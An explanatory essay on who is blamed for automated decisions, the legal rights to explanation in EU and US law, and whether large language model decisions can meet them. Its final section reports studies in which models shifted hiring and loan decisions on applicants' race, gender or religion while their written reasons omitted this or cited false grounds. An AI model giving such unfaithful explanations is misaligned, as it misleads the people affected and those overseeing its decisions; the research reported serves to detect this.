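In the first experiment, 209 people read about a technology firm's system that rejected a job applicant called Taylor. Some read no explanation, others read that Taylor lacked the necessary experience, and others read that the system had rejected Taylor for being a woman. The other two experiments, with 406 and 538 people, used stories set in a hospital. A system classified Taylor as a non-urgent patient, and after an eight-hour wait she either received medication or died. The last experiment added stories about kidney failure and about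 an African American patient, because doctors may lawfully use race as a factor in some decisions about kidney disease.

In the pooled results, an explanation that gave an ordinary reason had no detectable effect on how much people blamed the machine, the developer or the deployer. This counts against the first step of the 2022 argument, and also against the hope that explanations will direct blame towards the responsible humans.

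The content of the explanation mattered much more. People blamed the developer most when the system gave a discriminatory reason. The type of explanation accounted for about 17 percent of the variation in blame for the developer in the hiring experiment and 6 or 7 percent in the hospital experiments. For the deployer, it accounted for 8 percent in the hiring experiment and 1 or 2 percent in the hospital experiments, where blame for the hospital depended more on whether the patient died than on the explanation. Blame for the machine hardly changed. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each organisation for what it controls, since the developer determines how the system reaches its decisions and the deployer determines where it can do harm.

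Participants who emphasised the machine's role in their written comments blamed the developer more, not less, than others did, by about a third of a point. They may have seen the machine and its developer as one, or blamed the developer as they would blame a manager for an employee's mistake.

These experiments tested only part of the theory. The explanations were single sentences, not SHAP charts or counterfactuals. Participants did not rate how much Taylor was to blame, so the experiments could not test whether explanations shift blame to decision subjects. The questions also named the developer, whereas a real applicant may never learn that a separate company built the model. The first experiment was large enough to detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more, though pooling all three experiments made smaller effects easier to detect.

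Other studies suggest that the kind of reason a system gives and the way it presents itself both matter. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 people. Participants expressed less moral disapproval of robots that justified an action by the values it upheld than of robots that only explained it, even when the participants disagreed with the action. This goes against the idea that giving reasons attracts blame, but a machine that earns approval this way could still draw attention away from its developer. Lima and colleagues also mention an early study in which people blamed a machine's users less after the machine explained its mistake.

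Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes an experiment in which the researcher sometimes gave an AI system a name, age, height and hobby. People blamed the system more when they thought it had a humanlike mind. A chatbot's first-person explanation might therefore attract more blame to the machine than the same facts in a table, although the experiment did not compare explanations.

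### What happens when the machine cannot take the blame?

Participants in the 2023 experiments could give everyone the maximum blame, but a court dividing compensation has to make the shares add up to 100 percent, so any share given to the machine reduces someone else's. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 199 Americans acting as jurors. Each judged two of four accidents involving generative AI and divided the fault among the victim, the company behind the system, the person using it and the system itself. The researchers then told them that the system was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

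Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both cases, 69 (36 percent) assigned some of the fault to the system at least once. One participant judged a case in which an editor gave an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system and the manuscript leaked. The table compares this participant's answers with two ways of redistributing the 15 percent of the fault they assigned to the system.

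| Share of fault (%) | Author | Company | Editor | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| If the company took the system's share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| If all three shares grew in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

In this extreme case, the company's share of the blame fell by 10 points once the participant could no longer blame its product, while the author's share more than doubled. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the system, the victim or the person using the system ended up with noticeably more fault than if the company had taken over the system's share. In 26 of 95 judgements, they ended up with noticeably more fault than a proportional increase would have given them.

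The higher figure depends on assuming that the company should answer for everything its system does. Nguyen and colleagues find legal arguments for that view but do not endorse it, and they wrote two of the four cases so that the company did not contribute to the harm. The study also had no comparison group that answered twice without being told that the system could not be at fault, so some people may simply have reconsidered. Still, the proportional benchmark suggests that in about a quarter of these judgements, people turned blame for the machine into extra blame for the people around it.

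None of these accidents involved an explanation of a decision, so the experiment supports only the later part of the scapegoat theory, in which blame for what a machine does falls on someone other than the company behind it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) also examines blame for AI without testing explanations. In its first experiment, a user set a harmless goal and an AI system chose a harmful way to achieve it. People blamed the system more than the user, which seems reasonable, but the story included no developer for them to blame.

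### Does it matter whom the public blames?

A court can hold a developer responsible even if everyone else blames the machine. The judge in Houston examined what the school district had done, and the court in the Workday case rejected the company's argument that it had merely supplied a tool. Lima and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that laws seem alien to people when they depart too far from ordinary ideas of responsibility, and that public opinion influences which laws get made, as it did with genetically modified crops.

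Their reply is weaker than it looks, because the public does not seem to want developers to escape responsibility. In the 2023 hiring experiment, people rated the developer's duty to ensure a correct decision at 4.1 out of 6, and the machine's at 2.7. A law that held developers responsible would fit those views. Public opinion matters more directly where jurors divide fault, and in forums such as the press, where nobody has to apply a legal test.

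Explanations can also expose a developer, as the discriminatory ones did in the experiments. But Lima and colleagues acknowledge that no real organisation would announce that it had rejected someone for being a woman. A developer that chooses its own explanations can leave out the damaging one, whereas anyone can see whether a published formula uses sex as an input. But a formula that looks innocent can also protect a developer, as Smart Check's list of features might have done if nobody had tested the outcomes.

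### Who takes the blame for a readable model?

Lima and colleagues recommend interpretable models over post-hoc explanations. They reason that people can understand an interpretable model while the developer is still building it, which puts more emphasis on the developer's part in the result. They also recommend that organisations consider, before commissioning a system, whether it needs post-hoc explanations. If it does, they suggest that developers test the explanations on the people who will receive them, and perhaps state in each one that the system has no intentions.

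One proposal is for the law to define each party's duties before anyone uses the system. Developers profit from avoiding blame, so voluntary principles are unlikely to hold them to those duties, and companies can lobby for weak technical standards. Still, developers should not always take all the blame, since a deployer may misuse a model in a way that nobody could have foreseen.

The null results of 2023 do not weaken the case for binding duties, which does not depend on whether explanations change blame. The case for interpretable models is less secure. An applicant can see from the imaginary lender's point score, as clearly as from a counterfactual, that she would have got the loan with less debt. If that information makes her look responsible for the refusal, an interpretable model should have the same effect as a counterfactual. The 2023 experiments did not test this because they did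 not include an interpretable model.

A readable model may also expose the official who uses it to blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest human operator can absorb blame that belongs to the system's designers, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. A caseworker can say that she had no way to spot a black box's mistake, but if her screen shows a readable point score, her employer can answer that she should have noticed.

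Some officials should accept that responsibility. In Wisconsin, a judge gave Eric Loomis a sentence in the maximum range after seeing a COMPAS report that rated him high-risk. The state's supreme court upheld the judge's use of the report because other, independent factors supported the sentence, but it ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues think the ruling is a good way to prevent agency laundering because judges must give their own reasons, though they admit that a judge might invent those reasons after seeing the score. The ruling also focuses on the court that uses the tool, not the company that built it, though the company had said COMPAS was not designed for sentencing.

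A judge can reject a score and must explain the sentence publicly, but a caseworker with a long queue of files may have neither the time nor the power to disagree. Seeing the formula may not help her much either. In the New York flat experiments, it made people worse at correcting large mistakes unless something prompted them to look. An employer that blames a caseworker for following a readable score should therefore have to show that she had a real chance to notice the error and the authority to overrule it.

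## What does the law require of developers?

Lima and colleagues want the law to define each party's duties before anyone uses a decision-making system. European and American law already defines some of these duties, though none of the main rules requires a developer to build an interpretable model. Some rules require an organisation to explain its decisions, usually the organisation that dealt with the person the decision was about. Duties to keep records fall mostly on the developer.

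| Rule | What it requires | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | Explanation of automated decisions | Whoever controls the use of the personal data |
| AI Act, Articles 11 and 13 (EU) | Design records and instructions for deployers | Developer |
| AI Act, Article 12 and related duties (EU) | Automatic logs | Developer and deployer |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Explanation of the system's role in a decision | Deployer |
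| Product Liability Directive (EU) | Evidence in lawsuits over certain kinds of harm | Usually the developer |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | Specific reasons for refusing credit | Lender |

### When does a score count as a decision?

SCHUFA told OQ that its customers made the decisions. Whether SCHUFA was still responsible depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically, so the dispute was about whether a score is a decision and whether it affects people enough.

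The CJEU answered yes to both. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. On the effect, it relied on the German court's finding about how closely banks follow low scores. The judges also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in the law. OQ could not have demanded the logic behind the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision, and the bank generally did not have that information.

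An agency whose scores carry this much weight may therefore calculate them only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, she has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it and protects her interests. She must also be able to ask for a human to intervene, give her own view and contest the result. The CJEU treats this rule as a general prohibition, so an agency can break the law even if nobody complains.

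The ruling treats a developer as a decision-maker only when the lender draws strongly on the developer's score. A bank whose staff weigh the score against other facts, and often depart from it, would be making its own decision. Agencies and banks therefore have a reason to exaggerate how much thought the staff put in, and only records of what staff did with the scores would show how much they relied on them.

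The GDPR also puts its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. SCHUFA was a controller because it ran its model on people's files itself. A software company that sold a scoring model to a bank and never handled applicants' data would usually not be a controller. The bank would then owe applicants the explanation, even if the developer had told it little about the model.

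### A refusal over ten euros a month

The CJEU said much more about the content of an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she could not afford it.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming a trade secret. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and in 2019 an Austrian court held that this was not enough for her to understand her score. That judgment became final, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused because it considered that the agency had already told her enough, although the agency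 had added nothing since the judgment.

CK sued again, and the Viennese court noticed that the agency's information appeared to be untrue. The agency had sent CK a score showing very good credit standing, but the phone company had received an assessment that she could not be trusted to pay €10 a month. The court worried that the right to an explanation would be useless if companies could give false ones, and asked the CJEU how much an agency has to disclose.

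In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The agency must give a concise, easily understood description of the procedure and principles it actually applied, even if they are complex, so that the person can tell which of her data it used. If the agency had produced two different results for CK, it also had to explain the difference.

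The word "actually" matters for Hadfield's disagreement with Babic and Cohen over whether people are owed the real reason or only a good one. An agency does not comply with this ruling by citing a respectable ground for refusal that its model never used. The same objection applies to an explanation drawn from a simplified imitation of the model wherever the two differ.

The judges did not, however, ask for the model itself. Communicating a complex formula, "such as an algorithm", is not enough, nor is describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile like CK's, they suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A program can find this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, by running a black box on altered data, so a developer can keep its black box and still comply.

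Datenschutzbehörde (2025), a letter from the Austrian data protection authority to the trade body for financial service providers, interprets the ruling strictly. It warns that a general description of the scoring method will probably not be enough, and that the explanation must relate to the individual case. It adds that the authority can fine companies that fail to comply.

### Would a short point score satisfy the court?

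Suppose the imaginary lender decides automatically and sends its refused applicant nothing but the formula:

score = 2L + D + A

The formula is not complex, so the CJEU's remark about algorithms does not clearly rule it out. The letter would probably still be inadequate, because the applicant cannot tell from it what L, D and A stand for, which values the lender gave her or what total leads to a refusal.

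An expert whom the Viennese court appointed drew up a list of what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. It included the personal data the agency had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The CJEU did not adopt this list as a general standard, but it is a useful test for a point score, because the lender could meet it in a few lines:

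| Fact about the applicant | Rule | Points |
|---|---|---|
| One late payment | 2 points for any late payment | 2 |
| Debt is 45% of income | 1 point above 40% | 1 |
| Account is five years old | 1 point if under two years | 0 |
| Total | Refusal at 3 or more | 3 |

A filled-in copy of the model would very likely satisfy the court if it used labels the applicant understands and included a sentence explaining that one point fewer would have got her the loan. Without a separate explanation method, she can check the data, follow the calculation and see that either less debt or no late payment would have changed the result.

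The advantage of interpretable models shrinks as they get larger. A hospital could print all 56 terms of the additive pneumonia model, but the list would resemble the step-by-step description that the court considered too long to be intelligible. The developer would have to select the terms that mattered most for one patient, which involves some of the same choices as explaining a black box. Those terms would still come from the model's real calculation, though, and a sceptical patient could ask for the rest.

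A lender with a black-box model could comply by telling the applicant only that lower debt would have changed the result. The CJEU referred to variations in "the personal data taken into account" but did not specify how many a company has to report. The lender therefore keeps much of its freedom to choose among true explanations, which Bordt and colleagues object to. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release that does not bind the court, describes a slightly broader duty to explain how the company used a person's data as well as which data it used, and a single counterfactual would explain little about how the data was used.

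### Who gets to see a trade secret?

SCHUFA had refused to tell OQ its weights because they were trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that no country may impose such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against those of the person requesting access and decides how much that person may see.

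The same procedure applies to other people's data. The Viennese court's expert wanted the agency to disclose the scores it calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that its account could be checked. Because those scores are other customers' data, an authority or court has to look at them first. This allows someone independent of the agency to verify the explanation, even if CK may never be able to do so herself.

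This resembles de Laat's proposal to give oversight bodies everything and individuals an explanation of their own case. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary, describes the judgment as a welcome first step but points out that consumers still have no direct right to information an agency claims is secret. The arrangement also depends on the authority doing its job. In OQ's case the commissioner had sided with SCHUFA, and in CK's the city declined to enforce a final judgment.

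### Records under the AI Act

The GDPR gives a decision subject little information about how a developer came to design its model. The EU's AI Act goes further, but mostly for the benefit of regulators. Its heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including many that assess people for credit, jobs or welfare benefits. The Act calls the developer the "provider".

Article 11 requires the developer to prepare technical documentation before it releases the system and to keep it up to date. The documentation must include the main design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, what the system is meant to optimise, where the training data came from, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. This would answer several questions that a formula leaves open, such as why the lender chose to predict default, and the signatures would help with the problem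 of many hands. The developer must keep the documentation for ten years and make it available to the authorities, but does not have to show it to the public or the applicant.

Under Article 12, the system must be able to log events automatically. Developers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. OQ's dispute had lasted more than five years when the CJEU ruled. Unless another law requires longer storage, the log of a disputed decision could be deleted before a court asks for it.

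Article 13 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring interpretable models. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, developers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where relevant, how to read its logs. A recital in the Act's preamble, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 72*, goes further and refers to enabling deployers to understand how the system works. But recitals only guide interpretation of the law. Deployers can interpret a score without understanding the model that produced it, so a developer could try to comply by supplying a black-box model with a SHAP chart. The instructions need to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable".

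The law addresses the people affected by decisions mainly in two provisions. Deployers must tell people that they are using high-risk AI in decisions about them, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes in its guide to deployers' obligations. Under Article 86, someone whom such a decision significantly harms can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* shows that the person has to ask the deployer, not the developer, and that the right applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

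BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European federation of consumer organisations, interprets the second limit to mean that Article 86 does not apply whenever the GDPR right does. Since the GDPR right is aimed at fully automated decisions, Article 86 would then matter most when a person makes the final decision with a machine's help, such as when a caseworker rejects a benefit claim after reading a risk score. From 20 November 2026, the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive separately entitles people applying for consumer loans to a clear explanation from the lender when it assesses their creditworthiness automatically.

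BEUC proposes guidelines that would let people use the explanation to recognise a breach of the Act and complain to the authority that supervises the market. It also proposes that deployers explain decisions without waiting for a request, and give reasons if they refuse to explain one. A deployer that has only a score and a manual with little detail will struggle to give these explanations, as OQ's bank would have. Whether deployers can give them therefore depends heavily on how strictly authorities read Article 13, which determines what information the developer has to pass on.

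The Act may not cover simple models at all. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. If the imaginary lender's staff set the points in the three-fact score by hand, the lender would probably have no duty under the Act to document why they chose 40 percent. The GDPR would still apply to automatic refusals. If a program learned the points from data on past borrowers, the score is more likely to count as AI, even if it looks identical.

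### How the 2026 amendment changed the dates

The rules for high-risk systems should have applied from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gives the new dates:

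| Rules or systems | Applies from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as credit, hiring and welfare | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

National Law Review confirms that credit assessment and employment are among the postponed uses. The European Parliament and Council also kept an exemption for older systems. The rules apply to a high-risk system released before they begin only if someone significantly changes its design afterwards. A company could release a credit model in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and never have to produce the documentation. SCHUFA's new score dates from March 2026, so it could also benefit if it counts as a high-risk AI system. Among older systems, only those intended for public authorities, such as welfare algorithms,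 have a final deadline for compliance.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The amendment postponed three sections of the Act's third chapter, as the compliance company Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the postponed sections. The exemption for older systems covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so a lender using a system already on the market in 2026 does not seem to have to explain its decisions under Article 86, although the GDPR may still require an explanation.

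The amendment also lets developers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and under strict safeguards. Previously, the Act gave this permission only to developers of high-risk systems. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can now obtain documentation through the market supervisor when they need it for their work. An applicant who suspects discrimination cannot demand the design records herself, but she can complain to one of these bodies, which can obtain them.

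### When complexity counts against the developer

Lawsuits over injuries give developers a different reason to keep records. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A person who claims a defective product harmed her normally has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must protect trade secrets, but it can require the company to present the evidence in an understandable way.

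Under Article 10, a court must presume that a product is defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving them, particularly because of technical complexity. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions.

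A hospital might buy a model that makes the same mistake as the pneumonia models and sends home a patient with asthma, who dies. If the model is a neural network, his family may be unable to show why it rated him as low-risk. This difficulty could help them, because they would then have to show only that a defect was likely, and the developer would have to rebut the presumption. If the model is an additive one, the family's expert could find the asthma term in an afternoon. A developer that did not look for errors is not safe with either model. One that did look, and can prove it, is better off with a model in which the error would have been visible and with records of what its doctors checked.

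The directive does little for OQ or CK. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or private data. A refused loan usually causes only financial loss, and the directive covers neither financial loss nor discrimination on its own. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability that could have helped people who suffered discrimination by a hiring algorithm, but it announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

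### The reasons American lenders must give

For decades, Americans refused credit have had a right to know why, whether or not a machine made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It may not say only that she fell short of the required score or its internal standards.

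The official commentary on Regulation B requires lenders to disclose the factors they actually scored, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant cannot see what a factor has to do with repaying a loan. As in *Dun & Bradstreet*, the applicant has a right to the real reasons, but here in less detail. The lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short, and it need not disclose the weights or say what would have changed the result. The commentary also states that disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

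To select the reasons, a lender can look for the facts on which the applicant did worst compared with other people. The commentary accepts a comparison with people who only just qualified, or with all applicants, and other methods that give similar results. These can produce different answers even for a model that anyone can read. Suppose the imaginary lender finds these averages for points counted against people:

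| Fact | Refused applicant | People who just qualified | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| High debt | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Compared with people who just qualified, she did worse on debt (0.8 points worse than average) than on the late payment (0.4 points worse). Compared with all applicants, she did worse on the late payment (1.6 points worse than average) than on debt (0.5 points worse). The lender can list both reasons because there are only two. If it scored twenty facts but gave her only four reasons, the choice of comparison could determine which four.

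The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied the rule to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender may not use a model if its complexity prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding one's own model is no defence. It noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. In 2023 it added that lenders may not tick the closest reason on a sample form if that was not the actual reason. This guidance can change with the agency's leadership, but the duty to give specific, accurate reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, not from the circulars.

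### Can explanation tools produce those reasons?

Researchers from Stanford and FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, tested commercial and open-source explanation tools on credit models in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). They found that some tools could reliably identify facts that drove a model's predictions, but no tool was best for every purpose. This is encouraging for lenders, but explanation methods often identify different inputs as most important, so the finding does not settle which reasons belong in a particular letter.

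The legal standard is also low enough for an uninformative explanation to meet. In the earlier example, one lender refused people with both a late payment and high debt, another refused people with either, and SHAP gave the applicant identical values at both lenders. Both lenders could therefore tell her in writing that the reasons for refusal were "late payment" and "high debt". Both letters would be accurate, and nothing in the commentary requires either lender to tell her whether correcting one problem would be enough, as it would be at the first lender but not at the second. She could learn this if a European court followed the CJEU's suggestion about changes in her data.

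American law is also stricter about scores that lenders get from others. If a lender relied on a credit score from an agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, so it cannot answer, as OQ's bank might have, that the score came from somebody else and it does not know the details. Agencies therefore supply these factors with their scores. The developer owes the borrower nothing directly in this arrangement, but it has to give lenders reasons if it wants them to be able to use its product.

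### A secret score in a sentencing hearing

Criminal defendants in Wisconsin have a weaker claim to reasons for a decision than credit card applicants do. Eric Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS in his sentencing, arguing among other things that he could not contest the accuracy of his score because its developer kept the formula secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court rejected this argument, reasoning that he could check and dispute the information behind the score, which came from public records and his own answers to a questionnaire.

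This would have let him correct a typing error, but not object to the weight the company gave to a particular answer. The court tried to compensate by requiring a warning in any report that presents a COMPAS score to a sentencing judge. The people who prepare the report must state that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors, that no study had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders. The company did not have to reveal anything, even to the judges.

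One of the Wisconsin judges, Shirley Abrahamson, wrote separately that the court's failure to understand COMPAS was a significant problem in the case. The company that developed COMPAS had offered to submit a brief, but the court turned it down. The judges accepted the company's secrecy without seeing the information it protected. In a European credit dispute, a company that relied on secrecy would have had to give the protected information to the court or a regulator, which could then weigh its claim.

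### Can the seller of a hiring tool be liable?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied, shortly before one in the morning. He sued Workday, not the employers, although federal discrimination law applies mainly to employers.

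In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than just applying criteria that employers had set. The judge thought that if software vendors could not be liable as agents, employers could avoid discrimination law by handing decisions to software. She dismissed a separate claim that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 she let Mobley pursue the age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, a potentially very large group. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

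The reasoning resembles the CJEU's in OQ's case, although one dispute concerned discrimination and the other data protection. Both courts focused on what the software did to the applicant rather than on the contract. A developer whose product effectively rejects people is more legally exposed than one whose product sorts files for a human to read, and it cannot rely on its customers' formal authority to make the final decision.

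Mobley did not need an interpretable model or an explanation of his rejections to get this far. A claim that a practice disadvantages older people depends largely on outcomes. Lawsuits also let claimants demand records they could never get by asking. The judge has already ordered Workday to identify the customers that used certain AI features, information that applicants had no way of finding out. As a defendant, a developer must disclose information that American law did not require it to disclose when it sold the software.

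## Can decisions by large language models meet either standard?

An employer can give a large language model a job description and a résumé and ask whether to interview the applicant. The model is a neural network that its maker trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, and then to follow instructions. Unlike a point score, it can process free-text applications, and it can produce reasons for its answer on request.

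People can read the reasons, but they cannot follow the calculation that produced them. Even a small language model has about 8 billion parameters and uses nearly all of them each time it produces a word or part of a word. A person doing one multiplication a second would need about 250 years to work out the first word or part of a word, so the model is not simulatable. It is not decomposable either, because no single parameter has a meaning like that of the number 2 in the imaginary lender's point score, which is the penalty for a late payment.

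The employer's written instructions cannot replace a readable rule, because the model may not apply them as written. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four language models on 210 artificial résumés for 14 jobs. When they removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, one model's average score for it fell from 72 to 59.5 out of 100. When asked for a yes or no, the same model still shortlisted the weaker résumé every time.

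### Do the stated reasons match what changed the decision?

A language model generates its reasons the same way as the rest of its answer, so somebody has to test them too. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit something that influenced the decision, from unsound ones, which cite something that did not.

Researchers can find omissions in a model's explanation by changing one detail of an application and asking again. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, varied the apparent race and gender of job applicants. With simple prompts that warned against discrimination, the models showed almost no bias. Once the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent,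 interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white applicants and women over men. For Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers examined 63 résumés on which the decision had flipped with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and found that the model's written reasoning never mentioned either.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of search in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. One language model suggests details that might affect the decision and, for each detail, writes two versions of every application that contrast in it. A program then counts how often the tested model's decision changes, and in which direction. It flags a detail if the changes lean significantly one way and the model cites the detail as a reason in no more than 30 percent of the cases where its decision changed. The researchers tested seven models on job, loan and university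 applications and found such details for every model. Each detail shifted acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points.

In one example, two versions of a loan application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved people from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed. Someone who read just one of these responses would have seen an ordinary financial reason and had no cause for suspicion.

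The method can miss details that nobody suggests, and the edits may change more than the researchers intended. It also counts a detail as cited even when the model dismisses it. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models, sometimes calling them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". Calling a background irrelevant is not evidence that it had no effect.

Other experiments found that models gave unsound reasons. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four small models whether each numerical input in three financial datasets would raise or lower the prediction. They then used SHAP to estimate each input's actual effect. The models' answers matched the SHAP estimates 25 to 57 percent of the time on average, depending on the model and the prompt, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The questions were about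 inputs in general, not particular decisions, and SHAP has its own weaknesses, but a lender could hardly use such answers to explain its decisions to customers.

A refused applicant may be told that she lacks some qualification, and will want to know whether getting it would help. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested a model's complaints of this kind with quiz questions about subjects such as films. About 32 percent of the specific complaints were false, because the rejected option's profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. Where the fact was missing, Rastogi added a sentence supplying it. The added sentence changed the model's choice significantly more than an irrelevant sentence did in only one of three experiments.

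Stated reasons are not worthless, however. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, checked whether they help an observer predict what a model will decide in similar cases. The observers were five other language models, and the measure was:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers predict 80 percent of decisions correctly without the explanation and 84 percent with it, the gain is 4 of a possible 20 points, or 20 percent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, some involving predictions of income or of which employees would leave, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answer, so they seem to contain some information that an outsider would lack. But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led all five observers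 to the wrong prediction.

These results are compatible with the hiring and loan experiments. If an applicant's religion changes about 4 decisions in 100, an explanation that omits it can still help people predict most of the others. An applicant also cannot learn from an average gain whether her own explanation is misleading. Mayne and colleagues found no clear improvement with size among commercial models, so there is little reason to exempt the stronger models of late 2026 from such tests. A European company that must describe the procedure it "actually" applied would be unwise to rely on a language model's untested explanation.

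### What if a readable rule makes the decision?

A lender whose facts are already in a table may not need a language model. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, compared three small language models with a standard boosted-tree model on loan records. Given one borrower who repaid and one who defaulted, the boosted trees rated the one who repaid as safer 73 percent of the time, and the language models did so 61 to 67 percent of the time. The comparison was uneven because the language models had no training on past loans, but a lender with such records can use them to train an additive model or a point score.

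Language models are more useful for reading text. An employer could have one extract facts from each résumé and let a fixed rule decide. Suppose a software job requires backend experience, REST APIs (a common way for programs to exchange data), automated testing and SQL (a language for querying databases). The model marks each requirement as present, absent or unclear, and quotes its evidence. The rule is to interview anyone with all four, send unclear cases to a recruiter and reject everyone else.

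| Requirement | Evidence the model quotes | Model's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Backend experience | "Three years building services in Go" | Present |
| REST APIs | "Developed REST endpoints" | Present |
| Automated testing | "Wrote unit and integration tests" | Present |
| SQL | None | Absent |

The rule rejects this applicant. Her résumé also says she "designed PostgreSQL tables and reports", and a recruiter would probably have counted this as SQL experience, since people query PostgreSQL databases in SQL. If the employer sends her the table, she can point to that line in her résumé. Once a recruiter corrects the entry, the rule guarantees her an interview. If the language model had made the whole decision, correcting its stated reason might not have changed the outcome.

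Nobody can say why the model missed the line, so its reading of the résumé remains opaque. Errors also add up across the four requirements. If the model reads each one correctly 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will misread at least one for about 19 percent of fully qualified applicants (1 − 0.95⁴).

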